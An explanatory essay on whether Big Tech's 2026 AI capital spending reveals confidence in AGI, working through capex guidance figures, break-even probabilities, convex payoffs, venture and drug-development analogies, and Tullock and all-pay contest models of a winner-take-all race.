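# Winner-take-all payoffs and heavy AI investment under low success probabilities

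## What AI spending is said to prove, and the argument that it proves less

Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta expect to invest a combined $720 billion to $740 billion in long-lived assets in 2026, much of it in data centers and chips for artificial intelligence. Some observers take such sums as proof that the companies' leaders expect artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work people do, to arrive soon. One counterargument is that if the leader in AGI would win an enormous prize, a company can have good reason to spend heavily on the race even if it thinks AGI is unlikely. Outsiders could then infer less about a company's beliefs from its budget than they suppose.

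Capital expenditure, or capex, is money spent on long-lived assets. A hyperscaler is a company that runs very large data centers; the term covers the four companies above and Oracle. A frontier lab develops the most capable AI models; examples are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The two groups overlap because Alphabet owns Google DeepMind.

### The size of the bill

The total comes from adding up what each company told investors to expect. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, set the October guidance beside that of January and July (all figures in billions of dollars for 2026):

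| Company | January | July | October |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Amazon | 200 | 220 | 220 |
| Alphabet | 175–185 | 195–205 | 195–205 |
| Meta | 115–135 | 130–145 | 135–145 |
| Microsoft | over 140 (estimate) | 175 | 170 |
| Total | over 640 | 720–745 | 720–740 |

Other accounts of the companies' results agree with these figures. *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (Chittum, 2026) reports that Amazon repeated its $220 billion figure and that Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, gave about $170 billion for the calendar year. Xinhua's *Meta's Q3 revenue rises 26 pct, operating profit falls 37 pct* (2026) gives the same range for Meta. Microsoft has cut its figure slightly since July because outside suppliers delivered capacity late. Hood said that demand still exceeded supply, so the cut is not a sign of cooling interest.

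Spending can fall short of guidance. But the four companies had already spent over $515 billion by the end of September, so they would need to spend another $205–225 billion in the last quarter, compared with about $210 billion in the third. Alphabet and Meta would need larger increases than the group as a whole. Alphabet would have to go from $51.4 billion in the third quarter to at least $63 billion in the fourth, and Meta from $34.9 billion to at least $49 billion.

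*AI Capex Arms Race*, an analysis from early 2026, cites a Goldman Sachs figure of $477 billion for the four companies' spending over the three years before 2025. They plan to spend about 50% more than that in 2026 alone. Fitzgerald estimates that their spending in the third quarter of 2026 equaled 84% of their total for 2024, which implies about $250 billion for 2024 and leaves roughly $225 billion for 2022 and 2023 together. By this rough calculation, which mixes two different counts, the companies now spend more than six times as much per year as they averaged in 2022 and 2023.

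Forecasters have had trouble keeping up with the spending. In the same analysis, Goldman projected $1.15 trillion for 2025 to 2027 combined. Gerut (2026), in *Meta's revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion*, reports that by October Melissa Otto, an analyst at S&P Global, had technology infrastructure capex at $404 billion in 2025 and $790 billion in 2026. Those two years alone exceed Goldman's three-year total, and Otto expected another $1.2 trillion in 2027. Otto may be counting more companies than Goldman did. The research firm TrendForce certainly is, since it includes Oracle and four Chinese firms. Telecompaper's *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027* puts TrendForce's 2026 estimate at $957 billion.

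None of these totals precisely measures spending on AI, let alone on AGI. Amazon's cloud division accounted for only $51.1 billion of the company's $78.7 billion total in the third quarter. Meta's capex includes principal payments on finance leases, a form of renting that is close to buying. The totals also omit some spending. Meta owns a fifth of two data center projects in Louisiana and Texas, expected to cost $41 billion, and will rent the finished buildings. Fitzgerald could not tell whether even Meta's fifth would appear in its reported capex.

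The spending has begun to exceed the cash coming in at most of the companies. Free cash flow is the cash a business has left after running its operations and paying for its capex. The four companies' combined free cash flow was $62.4 billion over the twelve months to September 2026, down from $209.1 billion a year earlier, and in the latest quarter it was negative at Amazon, Alphabet and Meta. Rijo (2026) reports in *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit* that Alphabet's capex for the quarter was 121% of the cash its operations brought in. The company sold $28.7 billion of notes and $12.4 billion of new shares, and bought back no stock. Tax payments and a growing stock of unsold goods also used up cash. Still, capex had more than doubled in a year, and Alphabet has promised suppliers a further $924 billion in purchases.

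### From spending to belief

Economists speak of revealed preference when they infer what someone wants or believes from what that person chooses. They favor this method because people usually risk more by acting on a belief than by stating it. By this reasoning, the people who approve the hyperscalers' AI budgets must think AGI is near, because a board would hardly borrow, issue shares and give up most of the company's free cash flow for a technology it expected to disappoint. These people also see unreleased models and internal forecasts, so, on this argument, everyone else should move some way toward their view.

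Both David Cahn, of the venture capital firm Sequoia, and a contributor to the forum LessWrong have drawn versions of this inference. In 2026, Wachter and Wachter went further and estimated a probability from investment data.

The companies' own explanations support the inference to varying degrees. Fitzgerald's company-by-company tally records no mentions of superintelligence for Amazon or Alphabet in the October results. Amazon's management talked about cloud customers and said that its cloud division could grow by more than 40% in both 2027 and 2028. Meta (2026), by contrast, opens its results with its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, talking about "delivering personal superintelligence for everyone." Superintelligence usually means AI that outperforms people, which is a higher bar than AGI. Amazon's and Alphabet's silence on the subject is weak evidence of what their executives believe,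 because shareholders on an earnings call want to know about the next few years' revenue, and executives would have reason to avoid discussing AGI whatever they privately thought of it.

### Two executives on the risk of spending too little

The best-known statement of the counterargument came on July 23, 2024, when Sundar Pichai, Alphabet's chief executive, told analysts that "the risk of underinvesting is dramatically greater than the risk of overinvesting." SiliconANGLE (2024) has "significantly" for "dramatically", but reports agree on the substance, including his further remark that failing to invest enough to be at the front had the much larger downside. Pichai was defending an increase in capex, which had reached $13 billion that quarter. The NZ Herald put the figure for the same quarter of 2023 at $6.9 billion. Ruth Porat, then finance chief, expected about $12 billion a quarter for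 the rest of 2024, according to CFO Dive (2024). Alphabet's quarterly capex has nearly quadrupled since then.

Pichai said that one risk was greater than another, but he gave no probability. "Risk" can mean how likely a loss is, how large it would be, or the two multiplied together, and he did not specify the likelihood or size of either loss. His statement would be true if the chance of a world-changing technology were 90%, but it could also be true at 10% if missing the technology were harmful enough, just as a household may insure against a fire it does not expect. He was also describing a technology industry in transition rather than AGI in particular, and a company can fear being late to ordinary, useful AI products without holding any view on AGI.

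Zuckerberg's version came in September 2025, in an interview with the journalist Alex Heath on the *Access* podcast, and it does concern something like AGI. A few weeks earlier, at a White House dinner, Zuckerberg had told President Donald Trump that Meta would invest at least $600 billion in the United States through 2028. Smith (2025), in *Mark Zuckerberg says Meta ‘misspending a couple of hundred billion’*, recounts that an open microphone then caught Zuckerberg apologizing to Trump for not having known "what number you wanted to go with." Meta's finance chief, Susan Li, later explained that the figure covered the company's whole American investment plan, including ordinary business operations. The episode is a reason for caution in inferring beliefs from announced totals.

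In the interview Zuckerberg said that "misspending a couple of hundred billion dollars" would be very unfortunate, but that "the risk is higher on the other side." He reasoned that if superintelligence is possible in three years, and a company has built its data centers on the assumption that it will take five, that company will be out of position for what he expects to be the most important technology in history.

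This is also a conditional with no probability attached. It fits low odds slightly less well than Pichai's remark does, because both scenarios Zuckerberg compares have superintelligence arriving, one in three years and the other in five. A listener could fairly conclude that Zuckerberg considered its arrival within several years at least a real possibility, but the remark doesn't show how likely he thought it was.

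Lazarus (2025) reports in *It's not just Sam Altman warning about an AI bubble* that, elsewhere in the conversation, Zuckerberg called a collapse of the AI boom "definitely a possibility", cited the railroads and the dot-com years as precedents, and acknowledged that Meta's survival did not depend on AI succeeding. So at least one of the largest spenders has said in public that the money might be lost. This only partly supports the counterargument, because someone can think a crash is possible and still be quite sure that the technology will arrive. The railroads were built and transformed the economy, but many of their investors lost everything.

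### The argument in six steps

Both executives compared the cost of spending too much with the cost of spending too little, without explaining why the second should be so large. *AI Capex Arms Race* gives part of the explanation. It argues that if AI produces markets in which the winner takes most of the value, a company that slows down is betting that the change will be smaller than its rivals believe, and few boards want to make that bet.

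In this argument, the prize is the present value of the profit that the leading firm would keep, which may be far less than what AGI is worth to society. The arrival probability is the chance a firm gives to AGI arriving within the life of its investment. For Alphabet, that life is generally six years for servers and networking equipment and seven to 40 years for data centers, so the arrival probability can be low for the servers and higher for the building around them.

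The argument then runs as follows.

1. The prize for leading in AGI is enormous.
2. Most of the value goes to one firm.
3. Spending more raises a firm's chance of being that firm.
4. Firms should maximize expected value, meaning the payoff of each possible outcome weighted by its probability.
5. So large spending is rational even for a firm whose arrival probability is low.
6. So large spending is weak evidence that a firm's arrival probability is high.

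Steps 1 to 3 are claims about technology and markets, and evidence could count against any of them. Step 4 is a rule for making decisions. No one can assess step 5 without numbers for "large" and "low", because a prize that justifies spending $200 billion for a one-in-five chance of winning it may not justify spending that much for a one-in-a-hundred chance.

Step 5 is about what a firm has good reason to do, while step 6 is about what an outsider can learn from watching it. What the outsider can learn depends on how likely this level of spending is from a firm that thinks AGI is probable, compared with a firm that does not. People who use this argument often move from step 5 to step 6 as though they were the same claim.

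How strongly the spending indicates leaders' confidence depends on how likely doubtful leaders would be to spend as much. As an invented example, suppose an outsider sees a 20% chance that a company's leaders hold a high arrival probability, and that leaders who do hold one would be certain to spend on the present scale. Seeing the spending should raise the outsider's estimate to only about 24% if doubtful leaders would spend as much eight times in ten, but to about 71% if they would do so one time in ten.

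Even if step 5 is true and doubtful leaders would be right to spend, they might not do it. Boards may be timid, lenders may refuse, and shareholders may revolt at a long shot however good its expected value. If only confident leaders end up building on this scale, the spending is strong evidence of confidence, even though a doubter could have justified it. Step 6 also fails if doubters do spend, but noticeably less than believers, because the amount would then indicate what a leader believes.

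Step 6 can also be true when step 5 is false. The prize may be much smaller than step 1 assumes, or competition might eliminate it, so that a doubtful firm would be foolish to spend $200 billion in a year. Such a firm might still spend that much if its executives overrate their own chances or copy their rivals for fear of looking slow. Doubters and believers would then both build, and an outsider could learn little from the building. Spending would also reveal little if a firm had enough paying cloud customers to cover the cost, because it could then spend heavily without considering AGI or needing the prize.

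To connect the two steps, the argument needs a premise that its defenders seldom state, that firms roughly follow step 4 in practice. People who draw the original inference need much the same premise, since they also assume that boards choose sensibly given their beliefs. The two sides disagree about whether a sensible board with modest expectations would have chosen differently.

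## Convex payoffs and the break-even probability

A board that expects only moderate progress in AI can still have good reason to spend heavily if its profits would rise more and more steeply as AI improved. Economists call such a payoff convex. Its average over all possible outcomes is higher than the payoff of the average outcome, so a board that is unsure how far AI will progress has more to gain from investing than one that is certain of the average outcome.

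Suppose that experts score the AI of 2032 from 0 to 10, and that a company's investment will be worth $4 billion times the square of the score. If the company is sure of a 5, the investment is worth $100 billion. If it thinks a 3 and a 7 are equally likely, the average score is still 5, but the payoffs are $36 billion and $196 billion, which average $116 billion. If it thinks a 0 and a 10 are equally likely, the average payoff is $200 billion. A wider spread raises the average payoff because going from 5 up to 10 adds $300 billion, while going from 5 down to 0 loses only $100 billion. If each point were worth $20 billion, the average payoff would be $100 billion in all three cases.

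By Jensen's inequality, E[f(X)] ≥ f(E[X]) for any convex function f and uncertain outcome X, where E is the probability-weighted average. The inequality is reversed for a concave payoff, which flattens out as the outcome improves.

The rule compares beliefs with the same average, so pessimism can still lower the value of an investment. If a company sees a one-in-five chance of a 10 and otherwise expects a 0, its investment is worth $80 billion, compared with $100 billion for a company that is sure of a 5. But the first company's average score is only 2, and a company sure of a 2 would have an investment worth $16 billion.

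### Skewed payoffs, winner-take-all markets and a taste for risk

Convexity is different from skew, though people often confuse them. A payoff is skewed when it is usually small or zero and occasionally very large, and an investment with a skewed payoff can lose money on average. Kerr, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf (2014), in *Entrepreneurship as Experimentation*, describe a project that costs $110 and has a 1% chance of being worth $10,000. The investor gets back $100 on average, and so loses $10. The project would make money on average only if it cost less than $100.

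Winner-take-all is a separate concept that describes how rivals divide a market's value. A firm with no rivals can have a convex payoff, and a winner can take all of a market that is worth little. Greater uncertainty also helps only some firms in a winner-take-all market. If a narrow lead pays about as much as a wide one, a firm that is behind gains from a wider spread of results because it might pass the leader, but a firm that is well ahead mostly risks losing its place.

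Buying a long shot doesn't require a taste for risk. A risk-neutral buyer values a gamble only by its average payoff, and so would pay $1 for a one-in-a-million chance of $2 million, because the ticket is worth $2 on average. Someone who pays $1 for the same chance of $500,000 must either enjoy gambling or have the odds wrong, because that ticket is worth only 50 cents on average.

### The break-even condition

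For the investment to pay off, AGI has to arrive, and this firm has to be the one that wins. Call the arrival probability p. The leading probability, q, is the chance that this firm wins the prize, given that AGI arrives. The chance of both is p × q. If the prize is V and the firm spends C whatever happens, its expected profit is

p × q × V − C.

The firm breaks even when p × q × V = C, which means that the lowest arrival probability at which the investment makes sense is

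p = C ÷ (q × V).

Suppose a firm spends $200 billion, a little less than Amazon plans to invest in 2026, and the prize V is $20 trillion. If five firms were equally placed, q would be 20% for each. Then q × V is $4 trillion, and the break-even probability is 5%. A firm that gave AGI a 10% chance of arriving in time would expect to double its money.

"A low probability of success" could refer here to the 5% chance that AGI arrives or to the 1% chance that it arrives and this firm wins. You can infer little about the first from the second. A firm would also have a 1% chance of the prize if it gave AGI a 20% chance and itself a 5% chance of leading, or if it was certain of AGI but gave itself only a 1% chance of leading.

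An investor's chance of profiting from AGI can be much lower than the chance that AGI is built. In *Will all this AI investment pay off?*, the blogger Sergey guesses that today's companies have a 70% chance of building AGI by 2040, then multiplies by the chances that an investor has picked the right one of five labs (20%), that humanity survives (80%), that money still matters (90%) and that investors are allowed to keep enough of the gains (20%). The result is about 2%. Including the last factor in the formula above would count the same problem twice, because V already includes only the profit that the firm keeps. Without that factor, Sergey's figures give about 10%.

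The break-even probability is very sensitive to the other two numbers, and nobody knows either of them well. For an outlay of $200 billion it comes out as follows:

| Prize (V) | q = 5% | q = 10% | q = 20% | q = 50% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $2 trillion | impossible | 100% | 50% | 20% |
| $5 trillion | 80% | 40% | 20% | 8% |
| $20 trillion | 20% | 10% | 5% | 2% |
| $100 trillion | 4% | 2% | 1% | 0.4% |

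Halving either the prize or the firm's chance of leading doubles the probability of AGI arriving that the firm needs to break even. In the top left corner, the expected return would be too low even if AGI were certain to arrive, since a 5% chance of $2 trillion is worth only $100 billion.

A $20 trillion prize is also very large. At a discount rate of 10%, it equals a profit of $2 trillion a year forever, about 19 times Alphabet's annualized profit in its latest quarter. A prize collected ten years from now would have to be worth about $52 trillion by then to be worth the same today. The assumed outlay may also be too low, because a race to AGI could take several years of spending. Spending $200 billion a year for three years would raise the break-even probability from 5% to about 15%.

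The formula assumes the investment is worthless if AGI doesn't arrive or a rival wins. If the data centers could still earn money or be sold in that case, the break-even probability is lower. The formula also applies to the whole outlay, whereas a board usually decides whether to add to it. An extra $10 billion has to pay for itself by raising q. If it raises q by only a tenth of a percentage point, the firm needs an arrival probability of 50% to justify it, even with a $20 trillion prize. How much q rises depends partly on what rivals spend.

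The expected payoff, p × q × V, already accounts for convexity because it averages the zero payoff in most outcomes with the enormous payoff in one. Adding a bonus for convexity would count it twice.

### Limited liability

A company's shareholders can have a convex payoff even when the company as a whole doesn't. They have limited liability, so they can lose what they put in but don't have to repay the company's debts. Robert Merton's 1974 model of corporate debt treats their shares as a call option, which is the right, but not the obligation, to buy something at a fixed price. If the company's assets are worth A when a debt of D falls due, the shareholders receive max(A − D, 0), as *The Merton 1974 model* sets out. They keep everything above the debt, but if the assets fall short, they get nothing and the lenders take what remains. In the interview *Model Mind* (2025), Merton describes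 the likeness between these shares and a call option as mathematically exact, and notes that Fischer Black and Myron Scholes had applied the same method to corporate debt.

Jensen and Meckling (1976) analyzed how this affects a company's choices. If a company owes $100 billion and chooses a safe project that leaves it with assets of $120 billion, shareholders get $20 billion. A risky project would leave assets of either $20 billion or $180 billion, with equal odds. That is worse for the company, which would have only $100 billion on average, but shareholders would get either nothing or $80 billion, an average of $40 billion. Compared with the safe project, shareholders gain $20 billion on average and lenders lose $40 billion.

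Borrowing could make AGI spending attractive to shareholders at an even lower arrival probability. In the example with a 5% break-even probability, suppose the firm borrows half of the $200 billion, has no other assets, and repays only if it wins. If the lenders charge no interest, the break-even probability for shareholders falls to about 2.5%.

But lenders can anticipate this. Jensen and Meckling point out that nobody would lend $100 million to a business whose owner had put in $10,000, because the owner would be tempted by projects with huge payoffs and tiny odds of success. Lenders will want payment for the risk that limited liability shifts to them. If they knew they had a 1% chance of repayment, they would ask for $10 trillion back on their $100 billion, before any interest. That is half the prize, and it would bring the shareholders' break-even probability back to exactly 5%.

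The effect is probably small at a company like Alphabet. Its existing business is very profitable, so its lenders can expect their money back even if AGI never comes, and its shareholders would bear nearly all of the loss. Shares in a frontier lab that had borrowed heavily and had little other business would be closer to the option in Merton's model.

### Uncertain growth

Share prices can be convex in a company's growth rate even if the company has no debt. A standard formula for valuing a share divides next year's dividend by r − g, where r is the return that investors require and g is the rate at which dividends grow. As g approaches r, the value rises faster and faster. *Was There a Nasdaq Bubble in the Late 1990s?* (Pastor and Veronesi, 2004 working paper, published in a journal in 2006) considers a share that costs 50 times its dividend when r is 20%. If investors knew the growth rate,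 it would have to be 18% to justify that price, but if they thought any rate within about seven percentage points of the average was equally likely, an average of 13.06% would be enough. A share certain to grow at 13.06% would be worth only about 14 times its dividend.

In this example, about a third of the share's value comes from the highest 1% of possible growth rates, those just below 20%. A small change in beliefs about the best case can therefore change the price a great deal, and the same is true of an investment with a $20 trillion prize.

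Pastor and Veronesi then apply a fuller model to the Nasdaq, the technology-heavy American stock index, on March 10, 2000, the day it peaked. Its companies were worth 8.55 times the net assets in their accounts. In one version of the model, investors expect these companies to earn three percentage points a year more than those on the older exchanges for about 20 years. If investors are certain of that advantage, the model gives a ratio of 4.87. Uncertainty with a standard deviation of 3 points raises the ratio to 7.41, and 3.38 points matches the actual ratio. That much uncertainty would also make prices swing about as much as they did, which is some reason to think it plausible.

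So very high prices for technology shares didn't have to mean that investors were sure of very high growth. The argument that AI spending doesn't have to mean confidence in AGI is similar. Both have a similar weakness, because a calculation that fits the prices doesn't prove that investors reasoned this way. Pastor and Veronesi acknowledge this, and they don't rule out irrational buying. Their model can also explain the prices of Amazon and Priceline only by assuming implausible amounts of uncertainty. By October 2002 the Nasdaq had fallen from 5,048 to 1,114, although one bad outcome can't show that the odds were bad beforehand.

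In 1999, a fund manager defended Amazon's share price in words close to those of today's executives: "being wrong isn't very costly, and being right has a high payoff". The claim that being wrong isn't very costly was reasonable for someone choosing shares for a large portfolio, but it is harder to defend for a $200 billion investment.

Advisor Perspectives' *This is How the AI Stock Boom Plays Out* (2025) infers from this research that AI share prices should fall relative to earnings as AI's economic importance becomes clearer. In the meantime, investors who pay for uncertain growth make it cheaper for a company to raise money by selling shares, as Alphabet has done.

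### Venture capital and drug development

Some businesses depend on bets that usually fail. Kerr and colleagues found that about 55% of the American startups that first received venture capital between 1985 and 2009 ended at a loss for their investors. Only 6% returned more than five times the money, but those accounted for about half of everything that investors got back. One of the winners was Google, in which Sequoia invested $12.5 million in 1999. By 2005 the stake was worth over $4 billion.

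More recent figures look similar. In *AI and U.S. Venture Returns*, Coats (2026) expects AI to bring venture investors a run of good years, as the internet did. Such years depend on a few investments, according to earlier counts by Coats, whose firm Correlation Ventures keeps a database of American deals. In the decade to 2023, less than 4% of the capital returned at least ten times its value, and 37% lost money. Since the early 1990s, about 90% of the profits have come from 20% of the capital.

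A new drug is unlikely to reach approval because it must pass several stages, and the probabilities multiply much as they do in p × q. According to Norstella's *Why are clinical development success rates falling?*, 47% of drugs passed the first phase of human trials between 2014 and 2023, 28% of those that reached the second phase passed it, and 55% of those that reached the third passed it. Regulators approved 92% of the drugs that companies then submitted. Multiplying these rates gives a drug entering human trials a 6.7% chance of approval.

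Large companies do somewhat better. Schuhmacher, Hinder and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking R&D success rates of leading pharmaceutical companies*, found an average success rate of 14.3% for 18 of them between 2006 and 2022, with a range from 8% to 23%. AbbVie had the lowest rate, but it also had Humira, an anti-inflammatory drug with sales of nearly $200 billion over two decades. Filipova, Boomgaarden and colleagues (2026), in *Need for NAMs*, found failure rates of roughly 80% to 91% since the 1960s. Several of these researchers belong to groups that oppose animal testing and have an interest in high failure rates, but their range fits the other counts. Roland (2026), in *IQVIA Institute’s Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal*, reports that success rates across the industry did not change in the latest year.

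Drug companies keep investing because the prize is large compared with the cost of each attempt. In *Valuing Pharmaceutical Drug Innovations*, Aryal, Ciliberto and colleagues (2026) use stock market reactions to company announcements to estimate that the average drug from a smaller firm is worth $2.16 billion. After allowing for risk and delay, they put the net value before human trials at only about $50 million. They estimate that, at the start of the search for a drug, the expected cost of development is $38 million.

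Sensible investors do fund projects that will probably fail, but they fund many of them, and most of these projects can succeed or fail independently. The companies that Schuhmacher and colleagues studied each tested 116 drugs and won 15 approvals on average. Even if each drug had only a 6.7% chance of approval, a company with 116 independent candidates would have only about a 1 in 3,000 chance of winning no approvals.

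Venture funds get the same protection by holding many companies. In simulations that drew on past deals, Coats found that a fund with eight companies had a 28% chance of losing money, while a fund with 100 had a 6% chance and the same average return. The median real fund started in 2017 had reached 1.89 times its investors' money by the end of 2025, according to Crowdfund Insider's *Venture Capital Fund Performance Analysis Reveals Industry Remains Top-Heavy* (2026), even though a typical startup does much worse.

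AGI offers far less of this protection, because every firm in the race depends on the same p. In the earlier example, there are five equal firms, AGI has a 5% chance of arriving, and the losers get nothing. A shareholder in one firm has a 99% chance of losing everything. Someone who owned all five would hold the winner if AGI arrived, but would still have a 95% chance of losing everything. Venture bets aren't fully independent either, and Coats notes that biotech investments did badly across the sector in the years after scientists finished sequencing the human genome in 2003. Still, a venture fund can usually expect results near the average, while a firm that makes one bet on AGI can't. The average is an even poorer guide when the stake is large enough to ruin the firm.

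Venture investors and drug companies also know their odds much better, because they have records of thousands of past attempts. Nobody has a record of past AGI races to estimate p from.

Investors also rarely have to pay the whole cost up front. For the $110 project that loses $10 on average, Kerr and colleagues imagine a test with a 10% chance of a good result, after which the project would have a 10% chance of working. The overall odds of success are still 1%, but the investor now spends the $110 only after a good result, when the project is worth $890 on average after that expense. The project is therefore worth pursuing if the test costs less than $89.

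AI companies can do some of this, since they build year by year and could stop if progress stalled. But they also commit to purchases years ahead, as Alphabet has, and a company has to build a giant data center to learn what it makes possible. Venture capitalists met a similar problem in biofuels and solar power, where a technology had to work at full scale before anyone knew whether it would pay. Kerr and colleagues write that, after a short period of heavy investment, most of them stopped funding startups that produced renewable energy.

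## How competition for one prize raises spending

A firm can use the break-even condition to decide whether to join the race, but not how much to spend. The firm in the earlier example spends $200 billion for a 20% chance of leading. If $100 billion would have bought a 19% chance, the second $100 billion adds only one percentage point. With a 10% chance that AGI arrives and a $20 trillion prize, that point is worth $20 billion, so the firm should join the race but spend closer to $100 billion.

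The right budget depends on what the last dollar adds. A firm should keep spending until one more dollar brings in exactly one more dollar on average, which happens when

p × V × (change in q per extra dollar) = 1.

How much extra spending raises a firm's chance of winning, q, depends on what rivals spend, so no firm can work out its best budget without considering theirs. Economists call this a contest, a competition in which spending raises the chance of winning and every participant pays its own costs, win or lose.

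### A contest that works like a lottery

The economist Gordon Tullock devised the standard model to study companies that lobby for government favors. Each dollar works like a lottery ticket, so a firm's chance of winning equals its share of total spending. If the firm spends x and its rivals together spend R, its chance is

q = x ÷ (x + R).

An extra dollar raises this chance by R ÷ (x + R)², so the firm has the right budget when

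pV × R ÷ (x + R)² = 1.

Now suppose that n identical firms compete. In equilibrium, meaning a set of budgets that no firm would want to change on its own, each spends the same amount x. A firm's rivals then spend (n − 1)x and the whole field spends nx. With these amounts in the condition, it becomes pV × (n − 1) ÷ (n²x) = 1, and each firm spends

x = (n − 1) ÷ n² × pV.

Suppose five firms each put the chance of AGI at 5% and the prize at $20 trillion. The expected prize, pV, is $1 trillion. Each firm spends 4/25 of that, or $160 billion, for a total of $800 billion. Each has a one-in-five chance of leading, which is worth $200 billion, so each expects a profit of $40 billion. At these budgets, spending another $1 billion would raise a firm's chance of leading by about a tenth of a percentage point, which is worth $1 billion.

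The total is fairly close to what the four largest spenders plan for 2026, but the match is not evidence for the model, because the total depends on the assumed size of the prize. With a $40 trillion prize, the same formula would give $1.6 trillion.

Economists call the share of the expected prize that the contestants together spend rent dissipation. Here it is 80%, and it rises with the number of firms:

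| Firms | Spending per firm | Total spending | Expected profit per firm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | $250 billion | $500 billion | $250 billion |
| 3 | $222 billion | $667 billion | $111 billion |
| 5 | $160 billion | $800 billion | $40 billion |
| 10 | $90 billion | $900 billion | $10 billion |

A firm with no rivals could win with a single ticket, so it would spend almost nothing. Nearly all of the $800 billion in the five-firm case therefore comes from rivalry. That spending affects which firm gets the prize, but in this model it doesn't make AGI more likely or bring it sooner.

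If firms are free to enter, they can use up the rest of the prize. Suppose it costs $10 billion to assemble a team and get started. Firms would keep entering until there were ten, because the tenth would only break even. Together they would spend $900 billion on the contest and $100 billion on entering it, which is the whole expected prize.

### How rivals' budgets affect a doubtful firm

In the lottery contest, whether a firm should raise its spending when its rivals do depends on how much they already spend. While rivals together spend less than $250 billion, a quarter of the $1 trillion expected prize, each increase in their spending gives the firm reason to spend more. Above that level, further increases reduce how much each of the firm's dollars adds to its chance of winning, so it should cut back. If rivals spend the full $1 trillion, it should spend nothing.

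This matters most for a firm that gives AGI a lower chance than its rivals do. Suppose the other four firms spend a total of $640 billion. A firm that gives AGI a 4% chance, instead of 5%, should spend about $76 billion, less than half of what each rival spends. Below 3.2% it should spend nothing, unless the investment has value beyond the chance of winning the prize. So competition can produce enormous budgets when every firm thinks AGI is unlikely but expects an enormous prize, but a firm that is more doubtful than its rivals doesn't have to match their spending. If all five firms gave AGI a 1% chance, each would spend only $32 billion.

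In the model, a firm can miss its best budget by a wide margin and still expect most of the profit. If four firms spend $160 billion each, the fifth does best by spending the same, which gives it an expected profit of $40 billion. It would still expect about $31 billion if it spent $80 billion, and about $33 billion if it spent $240 billion. Even a board that reasoned exactly as the model assumes might therefore not spend close to the predicted amount.

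### When a small lead is enough

In the lottery contest, a firm that spends twice as much as a rival has twice the rival's chance of winning. Spending could matter more than that in AI if the largest investment reliably produced the best model, or less if a good idea mattered more than another data center. Economists model this by raising each firm's spending to a power, r, before calculating its chance of winning. In the five-firm example, when r = 0.5, doubling a firm's spending multiplies its odds against a rival by about 1.4, and each firm spends $80 billion. When r = 1.25, doubling multiplies the odds by about 2.4, each firm spends $200 billion, and expected profit falls to zero. The arrival probability and the prize are the same in both cases.

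As r grows without limit, the contest becomes an all-pay auction, in which the highest bidder wins but everyone pays what they bid. In *The all-pay auction with complete information*, Baye, Kovenock and de Vries (1996) worked out all its equilibria. When the strongest rivals are equally strong, their expected bids add up to the value of the prize, and every bidder expects zero profit.

Fixed budgets can't be an equilibrium in an auction where losers also pay their bids. If everyone knew the highest bid, a rival could beat it by a dollar, and the losers would wish they had bid nothing. So the firms have to choose their budgets at random. With two firms and an expected prize of $1 trillion, each picks an amount between zero and $1 trillion, with every amount equally likely. Together they spend $1 trillion on average, but half the time they spend more. With five firms that all use the same strategy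 as one another, each spends $200 billion on average, but less than $62.5 billion half the time.

Real boards don't set their budgets at random, and they tell investors roughly what they will spend. But *Search Contests* (Ozdenoren and Erkurt, 2026) shows that firms can also compete away the whole prize when each follows a fixed plan. In the model, each player pays for one attempt after another, sees how good each result is, and decides when to stop. The player with the best result wins the prize. If the number of attempts is unlimited, each player stops at the first result above a certain standard, total spending equals the value of the prize on average, and each player's expected profit is zero.

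Suppose five firms compete in this way for an expected prize of $1 trillion and each attempt costs $10 billion. Each firm sets a standard that one attempt in 20 will meet, so on average it makes 20 attempts and spends $200 billion. These figures don't depend on how the quality of results varies, so they would be the same if most attempts were mediocre and a few were spectacular.

This result depends on firms being able to make unlimited attempts. If a shortage of chips, power or time limited each firm to ten attempts, the five could spend at most $500 billion in total, and at least half of the expected prize would remain as profit. AI developers face such limits, as Microsoft's late deliveries show.

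AI may not have a single winner, but sharing the prize wouldn't necessarily reduce spending. Ozdenoren and Erkurt find that, with unlimited attempts, only the average prize and the prize for last place affect total spending. Five firms would still spend $1 trillion in total if the top four split a $1 trillion prize in any proportion and the last got nothing. If the last-place firm received $50 billion of that prize, total spending would fall to $750 billion, and each firm would expect a profit of $50 billion.

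They say that AI laboratories resemble their model only loosely. A laboratory's earnings depend on both how good its AI model is and whether it beats the others, and more than one laboratory can profit.

### Who stays in the race

Unlike the identical firms considered so far, a stronger firm can keep some of the prize. Baye and colleagues show that, when contestants value winning differently, the one with the highest value expects to keep the difference between its own value and the second-highest. The contestant with the second-highest value expects no net gain, and the rest don't bid. A firm's value can be higher because it would earn more from winning or because it turns money into results more efficiently.

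Suppose winning is worth $1.2 trillion to one firm, $1 trillion to a second, and less to everyone else, after allowing for the chance that AGI never arrives. The first firm's expected profit is $200 billion, and the second stays out one time in six. Total spending averages about $917 billion, compared with $1 trillion if winning were worth $1 trillion to both firms. Spending is therefore highest when the top two firms value winning about equally.

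Executives might care more about winning than about profit. Suppose that each firm maximizes its chance of leading and accepts any budget that breaks even on average. In the lottery contest, a firm breaks even when total spending equals the expected prize, so the five firms would spend $1 trillion instead of $800 billion. If one firm could buy computing 20% more cheaply than the others, it could keep spending past the point where its rivals lose money, and in equilibrium only it would remain. If that firm wanted profit instead, it would spend less, and its rivals would start spending again.

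A race for AGI might have few serious competitors, either because the weaker firms see that they can't win or because the strongest firm is willing to give up its profits to keep them out.

### Spending more than the prize is worth

The firms' combined spending can turn out to exceed the expected prize, as in the auction with random budgets, but firms that know their odds can't expect it to. A firm can always stay out and lose nothing, so no firm would accept a loss on average. Some early work on Tullock's contest had suggested that very decisive contests might be an exception. Baye, Kovenock and de Vries (1993), in *The Solution to the Tullock Rent-Seeking Game When R > 2*, proved that expected spending doesn't exceed the prize in those contests either.

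Firms that overrate themselves can do worse. *Overconfidence in Tullock Contests* (2025) describes contestants who overestimate how much their own effort affects the result. In the five-firm example, suppose every firm believes that each dollar it spends counts as much as two of a rival's. Each then thinks its chance of leading is one in three, spends about $222 billion, and expects a profit of $111 billion. But the true chance is one in five, so each firm loses $22 billion on average, and the five together spend $1.11 trillion on an expected prize of $1 trillion.

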